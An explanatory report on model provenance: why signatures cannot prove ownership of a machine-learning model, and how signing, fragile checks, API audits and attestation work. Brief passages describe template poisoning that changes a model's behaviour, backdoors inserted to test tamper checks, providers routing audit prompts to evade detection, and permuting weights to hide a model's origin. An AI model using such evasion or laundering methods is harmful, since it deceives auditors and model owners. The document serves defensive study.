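# Why digital signatures do not protect machine-learning models, and how ownership can be tied to behaviour instead

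## What a signature proves and what a model's owner needs to prove

A digital signature is a short value, published alongside a file, that lets anyone check who approved the file and whether any bit of it has changed since. Signatures protect email, funds transfers and software downloads, and some developers now also sign machine-learning models. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, translation services and image classifiers run on these models.

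Large models are expensive to train but almost free to copy, so developers want a way to show that a model in someone else's hands came from theirs. Digital signatures do this badly, even when the cryptography is sound, because a signature ties a person or company to one exact sequence of bits. A model's value lies in its behaviour, and a vast number of different bit sequences produce the same behaviour, or behaviour so close that no customer would notice the difference.

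Disputes over the origin of models have already occurred. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two from 2024. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a language model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model that a business partner's employee had made public. The same year, the makers of a model named Llama3-V withdrew it after acknowledging that they had built it from another team's model without proper attribution. In September 2026, OpenAI alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had improved its models by wide-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers rather than copying its file (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

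### Hashing and signing

Most signature schemes begin with a hash function, which turns a file of any practical length into a short digest of fixed length. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies several such functions in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). One of them, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit digest whether the input is a letter or a film. Nobody can feasibly construct a file to match a given digest, or find two files that share one. Any change to a file will almost certainly change its digest, and the new digest bears no useful relation to the old. Flipping one bit of the file flips about half the bits of the digest.

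The signer holds two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) specifies the following procedure for signing a file F.

1. The signer computes the digest H(F).
2. The signer feeds the digest and the private key into the signing algorithm, which returns the signature.
3. Anyone who receives the file and the signature computes the digest again from the file as it arrived.
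4. The recipient feeds that new digest, the signature and the public key into the verification algorithm, which accepts or rejects.

If the file changes in transit, the digest in step 3 differs from the one in step 1 and the check fails. The check also fails if someone without the private key tries to forge a signature for a different file.

The recipient still has to know whose public key it is. NIST gives the example of a person who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims that the President of the United States signed it. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted organisation signs a statement that the key belongs to a particular owner.

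A valid signature proves that the key's holder approved these exact bits, but not that the holder made them. A thief can sign a stolen file with their own key, and the signature will verify. A copyist can also drop the original signature, because it is a separate piece of data. Stronger algorithms do not help, because they also sign a fixed string of bits. This includes the two August 2024 standards listed on NIST's *Digital Signatures* page that should withstand attack by quantum computers.

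### A model as a file and as a function

A trained model consists mostly of weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe these as the parameters that represent the strength of connections between the nodes of a neural network, and which training adjusts step by step to improve performance. Write θ for the whole list of weights. Together with the model's architecture, the fixed plan by which a computer combines weights and input, θ defines a function f_θ from inputs to outputs. For an image classifier the input is a picture and the output a label. For a language model the input is a stretch of text, cut into short units known as tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

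p_θ(x¹, …, xⁿ) = p_θ(x¹) × p_θ(x² | x¹) × … × p_θ(xⁿ | x¹, …, xⁿ⁻¹)

A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each fills a 14-gigabyte file, which the signer hashes. The customer never sees that file and pays for f_θ, the function the weights compute.

For practical purposes, two lists of weights θ and θ′ have the same digest only if they are identical. But f_θ and f_θ′ can be nearly or even exactly the same function when θ and θ′ differ in every entry. Comparing digests for an approximate match does not help, because the digests of two almost identical models differ as much as those of two unrelated files.

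Ordinary engineering often changes a model's weights. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) defines fine-tuning as further training on different data, usually in smaller steps than in the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on clinical notes. Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision to save memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the 14-gigabyte file to about 3.5 gigabytes. A model made by modifying another model's weights, in these or other ways, is a derivative of that model.

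Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher, without copying any weights. Developers do this to their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. An outsider can also do it through a public interface by sending many inputs, recording the answers and training on the pairs. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, calls this model extraction. Some extractors want a model that solves the same task about as well, while others want one that reproduces the original closely, including its mistakes. This difference matters for evidence because any two competent models agree on most correct answers, so shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying.

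What an owner can test depends on their access to the suspect model. With white-box access, the owner can read the model's weights, as anyone can when the suspect has published them. With black-box access, the owner can only send inputs and look at outputs. Lederer and colleagues consider white-box access often unrealistic, since whoever misuses a model has little reason to hand over the file. Some black-box interfaces return a probability with every answer, but *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting where the owner receives only the final text.

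### Four questions about a suspect model

An owner who suspects a competitor of copying a model may want to know any of four things: whether the competitor has the same file, whether the competitor's model descends from the owner's weights, whether it was trained on answers from the owner's model, and whose model it is. People often use "ownership" for all four, but evidence for one can be useless for another.

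A hash can show whether two files are identical, but whether one model descends from another depends on how they were made. Wu and colleagues state that their aim is "not to prove byte-level equality" but to decide whether the suspect still shows the behaviour of the source model's family. Similarity alone does not prove descent, because independently trained models may share public data and a similar architecture. *Training Leaves Traces*, a 2026 paper on comparing weights, warns that even when its score shows two models are related, it does not establish whether A comes from B, B from A, or both from a third model. The direction of descent also matters outside ownership disputes. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), a company that pays a vendor to fine-tune a particular base model may want to check that the vendor used it. The paper adds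 that a child model inherits weaknesses of its parent, so adversarial prompts crafted against the parent work better on its children than prompts crafted against unrelated models.

Distillation trains a student model on another model's answers. The student inherits no weights, and researchers disagree about whether it counts as derived from the original. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) classes distilled students as non-descendants, alongside independently trained models. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) lists distillation with fine-tuning and quantisation as a way of producing a derived model. Flagging a student is therefore a false positive under the first definition but a correct detection under the second, so a published detection rate means little unless the reader knows which definition was used. In this report, "derivative" always excludes students.

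Who owns a model depends on licences, contracts and law as well as on technical facts. Many developers publish weights so that others will fine-tune them, and a derivative of such a model may be lawful. Missing credit is not a sign of theft either. *modelDNA* (2026) puts the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million in July 2026 and cites an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of models on the site had no documented parent. For distillation, even the legal principle is unsettled. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if copyright does not cover a model's outputs. The burden of proof does seem settled. Lederer and colleagues report that it generally lies with the rights holder, and *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) bases its procedure on the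 maxim "he who asserts must prove".

A hypothetical case shows how much a signature helps an owner. A company, Alder, trains a language model for customer service, signs the file and keeps it on its own servers. An employee leaks the weights. A competitor, Birch, fine-tunes them on its own correspondence, quantises them to 4 bits and sells access through a text interface. Birch also rewrites the system prompt and reformats the model's replies. Wu and colleagues expect a suspect to do both.

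Alder cannot use its signature yet, because it has no file from Birch to hash. If a court ordered Birch to produce one, the digest would not match and verification would fail, just as it would if Birch had honestly trained its model from scratch. Birch may also have signed its file, and that signature would verify. The table shows what Alder could learn from its own signature in this case and three variations.

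| What Birch runs | Same file as Alder's? | Descends from Alder's weights? | Learned from Alder's answers? | Alder's signature verifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fine-tuned, quantised copy | No | Yes | No | No |
| A student of Alder's model | No | No | Yes | No |
| An independently trained model | No | No | No | No |

The last column repeats the first. The signature check returns "no" for the laundered copy, the student and the innocent model alike. Even the "yes" for the exact copy does not rule out that Birch has a licence.

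### What evidence of ownership has to achieve

Methods that replace the signature have to tolerate the changes that a signature is meant to detect. Boenisch collected the requirements that researchers had set for one family of these methods, watermarks, which an owner adds to a model to recognise it later. Most of these requirements apply to any evidence of a model's origin.

Fidelity means that the method must not noticeably worsen the model's performance on its intended task. Robustness means that the evidence must survive attempts to remove it. In Boenisch's terms, reliability means that the method should miss few stolen models, and integrity means that it should accuse few honest parties. Secrecy means that outsiders cannot detect the mark, and capacity means that the mark can hold information such as the owner's signature. Boenisch adds efficiency, meaning that marking and checking should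 be fast, and generality, meaning that the method should work across datasets and types of model.

Two of these terms, "integrity" and "reliability", are easy to misread. In cryptography, integrity means that a file is unchanged, which is unrelated to false accusations. Xu and colleagues' newer list for language models uses "reliability" for what Boenisch calls integrity, the requirement that unrelated models should not show the same signature. "Few misses" and "few false accusations" are clearer terms.

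A signature does very well on every requirement in this list except robustness. It leaves the model unchanged, takes little time to check and almost never matches an unrelated file, but changing a single bit of the model's file invalidates the signature. A more robust method has to give up some of this exactness, and the requirements then start to conflict.

The clearest trade-off is between missed thefts and false accusations. A test of origin usually produces a score, such as the share of secret inputs on which the suspect gives the expected answer, and the owner must choose a threshold. A high threshold misses stolen models that have been slightly modified, and a low one flags unrelated models. Boenisch points out that a test that labelled every model stolen would never miss a theft. The harm from false accusations grows with the number of models an owner checks. Someone who screened all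 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face with a test that wrongly flags one unrelated model in a thousand would falsely accuse up to 2,900 of them. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst failure such a tool can have, worse than a missed detection, and that ranking seems right for public accusations. The rate of false accusations is hard to measure because it depends on how every other model would respond, including models that nobody has trained yet.

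Making a mark more robust can lower fidelity and require more training. If the mark has little to do with the model's main task, the model in effect learns two separate tasks, and an attacker can erase the mark without hurting performance on the main task. Owners can prevent this by entangling the two tasks, so that removing the mark damages the model. One such method that Boenisch reviews required training on 150 to 200% of the original amount of data. Increasing capacity can similarly reduce secrecy, because a longer message generally requires more changes to the weights, and some marks shift the weights' statistical distribution enough for an outsider to notice.

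Secrecy also conflicts with the owner's need to convince somebody else. When an owner tests a suspect model with secret inputs, the suspect's operator receives those inputs and can train the model to stop responding to them. Boenisch's review takes this objection from Hitaj and Mancini. An owner who expects several disputes must therefore prepare several sets of secrets, or divide one set, before releasing the model. A model can hold only a limited number of these secrets.

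## What signed model files protect, and how to check a model without its file

A signature is poor evidence of ownership, but it lets people who download a model check that they have the exact files the developer released. Since 2025, developers have had a common format for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

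A released model is usually a folder containing the weights, often split into several files, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project whose contributors include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, recommends one signature for the whole folder. CoSAI argues that signing the files separately would force users to fetch and check many signatures, and that the files could get out of sync. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) therefore uses one signature on a manifest, a list of all the files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which works as follows:

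1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes the files' names and hashes into a manifest with a fixed layout, so that the same files always give the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file beside the model, whose own files stay as they were.
4. If the developer wishes, the program also records the signature in a public log run by Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software.
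5. The user's program checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected developer. It then hashes the files on disk and compares each result with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

CoSAI advises users to run the check just before loading the model into memory, because someone could alter the files after an earlier check.

Sigstore also removes the need to guard a private key for years, as *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) explains. The developer's software creates a new key pair, and the developer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account and typically expires after ten minutes. The developer signs the model, submits the signature and certificate to the log, and never needs the private key again. Sigstore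 returns a short proof that the log contains the new entry, which nobody can remove. An intruder who takes over the developer's account could still sign a malicious model, but the developer can watch the log for signatures it did not make.

Signing a model takes little longer than hashing it. Meiklejohn and colleagues signed nine open models on a machine with 240 gigabytes of memory. The smallest, at 14 gigabytes, took 1.4 seconds, and the largest, at about 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes. The steps other than hashing always took less than a second. The time rose steeply once a model no longer fitted in memory, from about 2 seconds for a 48-gigabyte model to 168 seconds for a 263-gigabyte model.

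### The case for signing every model

Attackers have already exploited the lack of such checks. Meiklejohn and colleagues list cases from Hugging Face, where researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens that could let an attacker upload malicious models under somebody else's name. Other researchers found more than a hundred models there containing malware. Some attackers used account names resembling those of well-known organisations.

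A signature would expose a model that an attacker uploaded with a leaked token, unless the token also let the attacker sign as the developer. It would also expose changes made by the hub or during transfer to the user. Look-alike accounts are harder to catch, because their owners can validly sign under their own names. Checking a signature helps only if the user specifies whose signature they expect, as the OMS command for checking Sigstore signatures requires.

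Meiklejohn and colleagues want models to have a system like Certificate Transparency, which was a response to the 2011 hack of DigiNotar. DigiNotar issued certificates for websites. Certificate Transparency keeps public logs in which website owners can look for certificates that nobody should have issued. The logs reveal a bad certificate and who issued it, but they do not prevent it from being issued. For models, Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could sign each one by default when a developer uploads it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* goes further and recommends that every training pipeline sign its models.

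CoSAI sees the signature as a way to hold developers accountable for their claims about a model. Besides the hashes, a developer could sign a statement of how it trained the model or how the model scored on a benchmark. If the statement turned out to be false, users would know which developer had made it and could stop trusting that developer.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also present the opposing view that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are changing too fast for a standard, and that any workable protection would add too much overhead. They answer the objection about overhead with their timings, and the one about changing tools by proposing to build signing into hubs rather than training frameworks. The objection about urgency is harder to dismiss, because their list of attacks includes many that a signature would not stop, such as poisoned training data and malware from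 accounts that users chose to trust.

Developers have adopted model signing faster than operators have adopted signature checking. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Yet *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still had to set up checks by hand when their servers downloaded models. Red Hat ships a tool that automates the check for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of servers.

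Few developers used earlier signing schemes. Hugging Face lets developers sign their uploads with their own long-term keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite measurements showing that fewer than 2% of its models were signed this way. The main public repository for Python software dropped a similar feature in 2023, after few developers adopted it and many of the signatures could not be verified.

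Developers also sometimes sign too few files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks on templates, the files that arrange a user's text before it reaches the model. Many deployments have signed weights but unsigned templates that anyone may edit, so an attacker can change the model's behaviour without touching a signed file. Signing the whole model folder and checking the signature when the model is used prevents this attack.

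### What a valid signature leaves open

Even a complete signature "tells the user no information about what a model actually does", as Meiklejohn and colleagues put it. A developer can sign a biased or dangerous model as easily as a good one. If the developer adds a benchmark score to the signed statement, the signature proves who claimed the score but not that the score is correct.

CoSAI nevertheless lists protecting intellectual property among the benefits of signing. It reasons that if a company signs all its models, nobody else can pass off a model as that company's. This protects the company's name. In a dispute over copying, however, somebody has released the company's model under a different name, so the copier does not want the company's signature on it.

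Because a separate signature is easy to remove, *DeepiSign* (Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal, 2021) proposes hiding the check inside the model. The method takes a short secret text for each layer of an image classifier and computes its hash. It then writes both into the least significant digits of numbers derived from the layer's weights, at positions that only authorised checkers know. A checker extracts both and tests whether they still match. In the experiments, fine-tuning and two kinds of poisoning broke the match. This is a fragile watermark, a mark that ordinary changes to the model should destroy. It reveals tampering to a checker who can read the weights, but a thief who fine-tunes the model also erases the mark.

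Legitimate changes to a model also complicate signing. CoSAI says developers must issue a new signature whenever retraining, fine-tuning, quantisation or distillation produces a new model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds the case of adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a base model without overwriting it. A service may combine a base model, several adapters and a prompt template while it runs, and that combination may never have existed as a file that anyone could sign.

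The files that people use often differ from the files that developers sign, especially when the model has been quantised. Many people who run language models on their own computers download 4-bit versions that third parties made from the developer's weights. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for such versions. Two contained no usable file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough about how its file was made for an outsider to rebuild it bit for bit and so confirm that it came from the stated source.

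The third party's signature would show only who released the quantised file. To connect the file to the developer's signed weights, a checker has to repeat the quantisation and compare hashes.

Liu and Tsai tried this on four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. The published information alone reproduced none of the main 4-bit files. After adding a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision chosen for each block of weights, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. The compiler setting controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is enough to change the stored bytes. One choice of this setting gave identical files on all the platforms they tested and worsened the model's predictions of text by only 0.06%.

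Where everyone is honest, publishers could therefore probably close the gap by recording a few more settings. But rebuilding does little for an owner whose opponent has something to hide. It would work against Birch, the competitor in the earlier example, only if Birch disclosed which weights it started from and how it changed them.

### Inputs that reveal small changes

The user of a hosted model has no file to hash. They send text or images to a company's servers, receive answers and have to trust that the advertised model produced them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why a provider might quietly use a different model. A smaller or more heavily quantised model costs less to run, and a busy provider may divert requests to whichever model has spare capacity.

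If the user or developer can prepare in advance, they can look for inputs whose answers depend unusually strongly on the exact weights. Suppose that a small change δ turns the weights θ into θ + δ. The model's output for an input x then changes by approximately

f_{θ+δ}(x) − f_θ(x) ≈ ∇_θ f_θ(x) · δ

where ∇_θ f_θ(x) measures how strongly the output responds to each weight. For most inputs a small δ does not change the label. A sensitive input is one for which this response is large, or for which two labels are so nearly tied that a slight shift tips the result. The tester records the original model's answers to several such inputs and later sends the same inputs to the hosted model. A changed answer indicates changed weights.

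He, Zhang and Lee used sensitive inputs in this way in 2019. In *DeepAuth* (2022), Lao, Zhao and colleagues train the check into an image classifier. They alter ordinary pictures until the classifier mislabels them, and keep those that are unlike its normal inputs. They then adjust each one until the scores for the right and wrong labels differ by less than 0.0005. A short round of retraining moves ten of these pictures just across the boundary between the two labels. A trusted server stores the resulting outputs and can later test any model claimed to be the original on the same ten pictures. Each customer's copy can use a different set of pictures, so the check can also identify whose copy it is.

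The retraining changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on two small image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and lowered it by 0.9 to 1.6 points on the much larger ImageNet. Lao and colleagues then altered the marked models to test whether the check would detect the changes. After they fine-tuned only the last layer, no model gave all ten expected answers. In another 1,000 trials they inserted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular pattern in the picture triggers. None of the altered CIFAR-10 models passed, even under a looser rule that allowed errors on up to 40% of the pictures. On MNIST, 2% of the altered models still gave all ten answers, and about a quarter passed under the looser rule.

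The sensitivity that lets the method detect tampering also rules it out as proof of ownership, which has to survive changes to the weights. As with a signature, Birch's fine-tuned copy of Alder's model would almost certainly fail the check, just as an unrelated model would. Lao and colleagues explain that a fragile check places its inputs right beside the boundary between two labels, whereas a robust watermark keeps its inputs far enough from the boundary that moderate changes to the model don't alter the answers.

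Researchers have since extended fragile checks to harder settings. *SDBF* (2025) looks for sensitive inputs when a hosted classifier returns labels without scores. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models behind an interface. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one unexpected answer doesn't show that the model has changed, and a tester has to compare patterns over many answers.

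A dishonest provider can also defeat special test inputs by recognising them as unusual and sending them to the genuine model, while sending everything else to a cheaper one (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025). Making the inputs more sensitive cannot prevent this.

### Testing a hosted model with ordinary requests

A provider cannot single out test requests that look like ordinary ones, but the answers to such requests carry much less information about the weights. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of four language models from that of their quantised versions, and accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name worked little better. The answers identified at most the model's family and developer, and a hidden instruction from the provider could often make the model name a different one.

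Checking a model by comparing its answers exactly, for example by hashing them instead of the file, also fails. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to hosted versions of two open models and ran the same prompts on their own copies. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so chance should have played no part. The outputs still never matched exactly, which Cai and colleagues attribute to small differences in how graphics processors calculate and in the software each provider uses.

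Token probabilities give a stronger signal because they respond to small changes in the weights. A user can compare them only if the provider reveals them and the user has a reference copy. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed revealed none.

Tests that use only text must also allow for honest differences between providers. A provider may choose a different temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, or add a system prompt of its own. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, makes this allowance explicitly. The tester needs a local copy of the advertised model and uses it to measure how surprising each hosted reply is. For the token at position t, the surprisal s_t is −log of the probability that the local copy assigns to it. H_t is the average surprisal that the copy would produce at that position,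 and σ_t² is the variance. The score of the whole reply is

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Replies from the advertised model should mostly score near zero. Honest changes to settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first picks the temperature that centres the batch's scores on zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. The test flags the provider if this count exceeds the highest count the local copy produces across 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations.

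TokenRhythm tried the test on 26 hosted versions of two open models whose providers it had judged honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. It then simulated a provider that answered 10% of requests with a different model. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 US cents, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. In the main comparison, two earlier statistical tests, including the rank-based test, detected none of the 10% substitutions when given the same allowance for honest settings.

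The exceptions matter because a provider would choose the substitute that is hardest to catch. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, the test with long replies missed every case at a 10% substitution rate and caught only 7% of cases at 25%. *API-TAIL* also counts providers that serve 8-bit weights as honest, so it does not aim to expose every quantised copy. The tester needs the advertised model's weights, so customers of closed models cannot run the test themselves.

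An owner would learn little from this check in a dispute. If Alder compared Birch's replies with its own model's and found a difference, it couldn't tell whether Birch was running a fine-tuned copy or an unrelated model.

### Attestation and proofs of inference

A provider that wants customers to trust it can offer much stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of some processors that protects the programs and data inside it from the machine's operator. The hardware can hash the software and weights it loads and sign the result, a process called attestation. The customer then compares the hash of the weights with one that the model's developer has published.

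Cai and colleagues measured how much attestation slows a language model with 8 billion weights on a single graphics processor. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens a second. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a commercial service works, it fell by less than 3%. They regard attestation as the most robust defence against a provider secretly swapping the model, but providers have to adopt it and customers have to trust the hardware maker.

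Zero-knowledge proofs of inference replace that trust with a mathematical check. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a value that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. Cai and colleagues note that producing these proofs still takes a great deal of computation for large language models, which makes attestation more practical for now.

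Researchers are looking for ways to verify answers with less computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) tests one such method against an attacker who changes the weights, the prompt or the intermediate calculations. The attacker tries to change the answer's meaning while barely affecting the model's highest-scoring outputs, because a check of only those outputs could miss the change.

Attestation and proofs of inference both tie an answer to one exact set of weights. Birch could load its fine-tuned copy of Alder's model into a trusted execution environment and publish the hash of that copy. Every attestation would pass verification, because the hardware would be running the file whose hash Birch had published.

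## Why the weights can change while the model behaves the same

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) considered identifying a model by a hash of its weights. They rejected the idea because anyone can fine-tune an image classifier slightly, which changes its weights but not its ability to label pictures correctly. They proposed a watermark made of secret inputs instead. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on ImageNet and then trained all its layers further on the same pictures. Its accuracy was 66.51% before the extra training and 66.62% after it.

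Fine-tuning is the most familiar way to change a model's weights, but someone who copies the model can also change them without any training and without changing any of its answers.

### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

A very small network is enough to show this. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies relu, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two results:

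f(x) = 2·relu(x) + 3·relu(−x)

The first unit has input weight 1 and output weight 2, and the second has input weight −1 and output weight 3. A file that lists the input weights and then the output weights contains 1, −1, 2, 3. For x = 5 the network returns 2·5 + 3·0 = 10, and for x = −4 it returns 2·0 + 3·4 = 12.

Swapping the two units does not affect the sum, but the file now contains −1, 1, 3, 2. Multiplying the input weight of the relu(x) unit by 4 and dividing its output weight by 4 then turns 2·relu(x) into 0.5·relu(4x). The file now contains −1, 4, 3, 0.5, and all four numbers differ from those originally in their places. The network still returns 0.5·20 = 10 for x = 5 and 12 for x = −4. It matches the original on every other input too, because relu(4x) always equals 4·relu(x).

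*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rules. Let unit j have input weights w_j, an added constant b_j and output weights a_j, and let σ be its activation function (relu in the example). The layer computes Σ a_j·σ(w_j·x + b_j), and reordering the units does not change this sum. Rescaling replaces a unit's (w, b, a) with (αw, αb, a/α) for some positive number α. This leaves the output unchanged only if σ(αz) = α·σ(z). Relu meets this condition, but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that sigmoid and tanh, two other common activation functions, do not.

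The number of equivalent files grows very quickly with the number of hidden units. Ten units can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and 58 units have more possible orderings than there are SHA-256 digests, so an owner cannot hash every version in advance.

Language models have the same symmetries. Many of them contain layers with three weight matrices, G, U and D, which compute

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux))

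where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit has one row in G, one row in U and one column in D. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, describe how a permutation matrix π, which reorders the units, can act on all three matrices without changing the output:

(G, U, D) → (πG, πU, Dπᵀ)

The lists πGx and πUx contain the same numbers as Gx and Ux in a new order. Since σ and ⊙ treat each entry separately, their result is reordered in the same way, and πᵀ restores the old order before D is applied. Multiplying a row of U by a nonzero α and dividing the matching column of D by α also leaves the output unchanged. This rescaling works for any σ, not only relu, because Ux does not pass through σ.

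Attention layers, in which a language model combines information from different tokens, allow still more changes to the weights that leave the model's behaviour the same. They compare tokens using the product of two weight matrices, W^Q(W^K)ᵀ. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that replacing W^Q with W^Q·g⁻¹ and W^K with W^K·gᵀ gives the same product for any invertible matrix g. Many recent models rotate the vectors these matrices produce according to each token's position before comparing them, which leaves fewer choices of g.

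On a real computer, rounding can make the outputs of these rewritten models differ from the original's, usually only in the last digits. Multiplying by 4 is normally exact in binary arithmetic, but multiplying by 3 can require rounding, and adding many numbers in a new order can change the rounding.

Engineers ordinarily have little reason to shuffle hidden units, so a shuffled copy would suggest that somebody wanted to hide where it came from. Shuffling requires only a short program and no training data.

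### Rounding the weights

Rounding, by contrast, is routine. Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. This format cannot represent 0.1 exactly. The nearest values on either side are 0.099609375 and 0.10009765625, so converting a model from 32 bits to bfloat16 changes 0.1 to 0.10009765625, the closer of the two, along with every other weight between about 0.09985 and 0.10034.

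Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits takes larger steps. Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022), in *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, give a simple formula:

w_q = ⌊w/δ⌋ × δ, where δ = 2·w_max / 2ⁿ

Here w_max is the largest absolute value among the weights, n is the number of bits, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. If w_max is 0.8, then 4 bits give a step δ of 0.1, and a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.3. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625 and the weight becomes 0.36875. Practical methods reduce the error by rounding to the nearest step and using a separate step size for each small group of weights. Few weights already lie exactly on a step, so rounding changes nearly all of them.

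Storing a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 reduces accuracy very little. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of one language model on 32 benchmarks. The 8-bit version did better on 17 and worse on 15, and the average difference was 0.06 percentage points. Kurtic and colleagues ran over 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 models, which have 8 to 405 billion weights. According to the summary in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), an 8-bit floating-point format had no measurable effect, while 8-bit integers lowered scores by 1 to 3%.

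How much accuracy a model loses at 4 bits depends on what else gets rounded besides the weights. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) collects published measurements for mid-sized language models. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits lowered scores by 0.43 to 1.43 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by up to about 4 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A provider can also round the activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates for each input. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, the three models in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) kept 86 to 97% of their original accuracy. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports a similar drop, from more than 99% of the original accuracy in 8-bit formats to between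 88 and 96.5% in two 4-bit formats.

Someone who wants to sell a copied model can store its weights in a number format that loses little accuracy. The rounding always changes the hash, even when its effect is too small for any benchmark to detect.

### Why many different weights fit the same data

Fine-tuning can preserve accuracy because large networks are over-parameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training data. For example, a model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x + w₂x², fits the single training example f(1) = 5 perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 5. The pairs of weights that satisfy this equation form a straight line, and moving along it keeps the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, at zero. The model's outputs for other inputs can still change. For x = 2, the weights (5, 0) give 10 and the weights (2, 3) give 16.

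In a large network, the weight settings that solve a task form regions with many dimensions. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (*Flat oceans*, 2026) mapped such regions in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They looked for directions in which the weights of one layer could move, at least a little, without changing the outputs for 10,000 training pictures. In the second and third hidden layers of well-trained ReLU networks, 16 to 64% of all directions allowed this.

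ReLU explains much of this freedom to change the weights. If a unit outputs zero for a picture, changing its input weights does not affect the answer for that picture as long as the output stays zero. A change to those weights only has to cancel out on the pictures that activate the unit. In one network, Lanzillotta and Hofmann could typically move the weights about 300 times further in the directions they had identified than in random directions before the outputs changed noticeably.

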